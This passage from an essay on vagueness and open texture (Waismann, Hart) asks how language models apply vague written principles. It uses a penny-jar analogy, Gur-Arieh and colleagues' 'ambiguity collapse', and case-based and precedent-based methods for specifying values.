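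With the original principles, the language model that read the whole constitution matched people's choices slightly more often than the majority vote did (64.5% against 60.7%). Clifford and colleagues suggest that it filled gaps in the constitution from its own background preferences. Filling gaps this way is the advantage of a learned concept, but it means that someone who reads the constitution can't tell how the system will decide.

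### Cases nobody foresaw

Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that no definition of an ordinary word for things in the world could be complete. Chemists can define gold by its spectrum, but suppose they found a substance that passed every chemical test for gold and also gave off a new kind of radiation. They couldn't decide from the definition whether to call it gold. Waismann called this feature of words open texture and described it as something like the possibility of vagueness. Ogleznev explains in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (2022) that more accurate rules can settle known doubtful cases, but new circumstances can always produce others. Mathematical terms such as "natural number" do have complete definitions. J. L. Austin made a similar point to Waismann's about a goldfinch that explodes or quotes Virginia Woolf. He wrote that we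 wouldn't say we had been wrong to call it a goldfinch, because "we don't know what to say".

Hart applied the idea to law, using more ordinary examples. A rule that forbids vehicles in a park clearly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart distinguished a word's core of settled meaning from a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Some scholars think Waismann and Hart were describing different things, since cases like the roller skates are easy to foresee. Zeifert argues that they differ only in degree. Waismann asks what to call a strange object, while Hart starts with a word in a rule and asks what it covers, so a much smaller oddity is enough to cause doubt.

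The penny jar also has unforeseen cases. Every rule so far has been about the number of pennies, but suppose one of them is a rare coin worth thousands of dollars, and a visitor who recognises it takes only that one. A person asked whether this is permissible may hesitate and realise that the rule about numbers never covered such coins.

A network with a threshold gives an output for the rare coin just as it does for any other, so its outputs have no open texture, though what it should output can still be an open question. Two networks that give the same outputs for every ordinary use of the jar might give different ones for the rare coin, and neither output would show that the case was unusual.

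Broad training does make this less common. The householder may never have thought about rare coins, but the training text probably includes many stories of people who profit from what others don't know, and a network can generalise from those. It is harder to see how learning could help when people have not yet formed a view. Caputo quotes Hart's remark that anyone who makes rules for the future has two handicaps, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". More text can reduce the ignorance. But if nobody has decided whether the point of forbidding cruelty is to prevent pain or to prevent people from minding it, the text contains no settled aim for a network to learn. The network's verdict on the imaginary drug will then be a guess about a choice people have not yet made.

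### Deciding borderline cases silently

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model applies only one of several legitimate interpretations of a term, bypassing the ways people would normally argue about its meaning. The concept also covers vague terms with only one sense. They object partly because models erase borderline cases, both those between two categories and those that fit no available category. For example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find books depicting "sex acts". The Bible would be a borderline case, but a "yes" or "no" answer would hide this.

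An American insurance case shows how this could affect a court. The case depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", and Judge Kevin Newsom consulted a language model about the word's ordinary meaning. The model's output was yes, with a tidy explanation, but other prompts produced the opposite answer. People also settle unclear cases every day, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models differ in important ways. One model may settle the same question for millions of users, who often treat its answer as final. There is usually no record of its reasons and no procedure for appeal.

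They also object to the way He and colleagues treat disagreement as noise. Models may disagree about what benefits humanity because thoughtful people do too, and forcing the models to agree would only conceal this. The objection is convincing for the rule about benefiting humanity, but less so for the rule about cruelty, where the new wording seems mainly to have clarified whether responses on unrelated subjects comply.

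The obvious reply is that the school has to decide whether to keep or remove the Bible, since leaving it on the shelf while people argue is also a decision. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful, and they object only when the choice causes one of the harms they describe. Referring every dispute to a person would be impractical for the rules that cause the most disagreement. If a system referred a conversation to a person whenever He and colleagues' panel disagreed about humanity's benefit, it would refer more than 85% of conversations.

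The complaint is therefore strongest against systems that decide borderline cases without explanation. A system can remove a book and also report that the case was borderline, which passages made it so, and how to appeal. The adjacent-pair proof still applies, since the label "borderline" must start and stop somewhere. But a mistake about where it starts does less harm, because the person affected can still challenge the decision.

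Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe one way to find such cases, which comes from Dave Willner's work on content moderation. A model judges each post under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts conflict, the post goes to the people who write the policy, who may then clarify it. This method uses disagreement, which He and colleagues tried to remove, to find where somebody needs to make a choice. But it will miss many borderline cases. If paraphrasing moves a model's cutoff only between 190 and 210 pennies, the method will flag at most 20 numbers, while in Baima's diagram everything from 3 to 2,999 is borderline.

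### Ruling on one case at a time

Courts have long had to apply value words that nobody can define. American courts sometimes refuse to apply them, and in 1971 the Supreme Court struck down a Cincinnati ordinance against "annoying" gatherings because it was too vague. More often, a judge decides the case at hand, gives reasons and leaves other cases open. In Hart's view, a judge deciding a case in the penumbra of a rule, where it is unclear whether the rule applies, has to make "a fresh choice between open alternatives". Later judges must follow that decision as precedent or distinguish it from their own case, so the rule's meaning becomes more definite over time without anyone defining it.

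Caputo recommends adapting this method for AI models. He draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that people often agree about a particular case while disagreeing about the principle behind it. Two people may agree that a teacher was cruel to mock a pupil, one because it hurt the child and the other because it abused authority. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. Such agreements let people with different values share a set of decided cases.

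A team at the University of Washington has started to build a collection of such cases for AI. The researchers took real questions from a legal advice forum and asked experts which facts, such as the user's age or location, would change the best response. A language model then generated versions of each case that differed in those facts, and members of the public judged possible responses to them. If only the age varies, the versions are much like a sorites series, and the judgments show where people want the response to change. Caputo reports that the team had not yet used the collection to train a model. He proposes combining it with written principles. People would first choose a principle such as fairness, then specify what it means to them by ruling on cases that a model generates.

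Cases alone don't determine how to extend them to new cases. Hart imagined a father who takes off his hat on entering a church and tells his son to do as he does. The son can't tell from the example whether it matters which hand he uses or how quickly he moves. Sunstein accepts that any two cases are alike and different in endless ways, so a judge needs some further idea of which similarities matter. The Washington team gets that idea from its experts. Caputo worries that experts will overlook what other people care about and would rather let the public decide, but under either approach someone has to supply the idea.

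Precedents can also reproduce the heap argument, and the limit they set then depends on the order in which people ask. Suppose a householder has allowed someone to take 150 pennies and refused someone 260, and now decides each new case like the nearest earlier one. If the next request is for 210, the householder refuses, because 210 is closer to 260. A request for 190 is then closer to 210 than to 150, so the householder refuses it too, and then refuses 175 and 165 for the same reason. But if the next request had been for 200, the householder would have allowed it, and then 225 and 240.

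A good judge can stop the slide by giving a reason, such as that the jar must still have enough change for the next visitor, instead of simply measuring distances. A later judge can reject a precedent whose reason doesn't fit the new facts. The reason won't pick out an exact number, and if enough cases come up, two adjacent ones will still get different rulings. But the people who draw the line are known, they have to defend it, and they draw it only as finely as actual disputes require. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that courts may also rule narrowly or decline to rule when a question isn't ready.

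Training a network on the precedents could easily lose this advantage. A network given only the rulings on 150 and 260 pennies would learn a cutoff somewhere between them and give verdicts on all the numbers no one had considered. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest instead that a model could compare a new case with decided examples and explain which it resembles more. If asked about 200 pennies, such a model could answer that 150 was allowed and 260 refused, that nobody has ruled on anything in between, and that the visitor should ask the householder.
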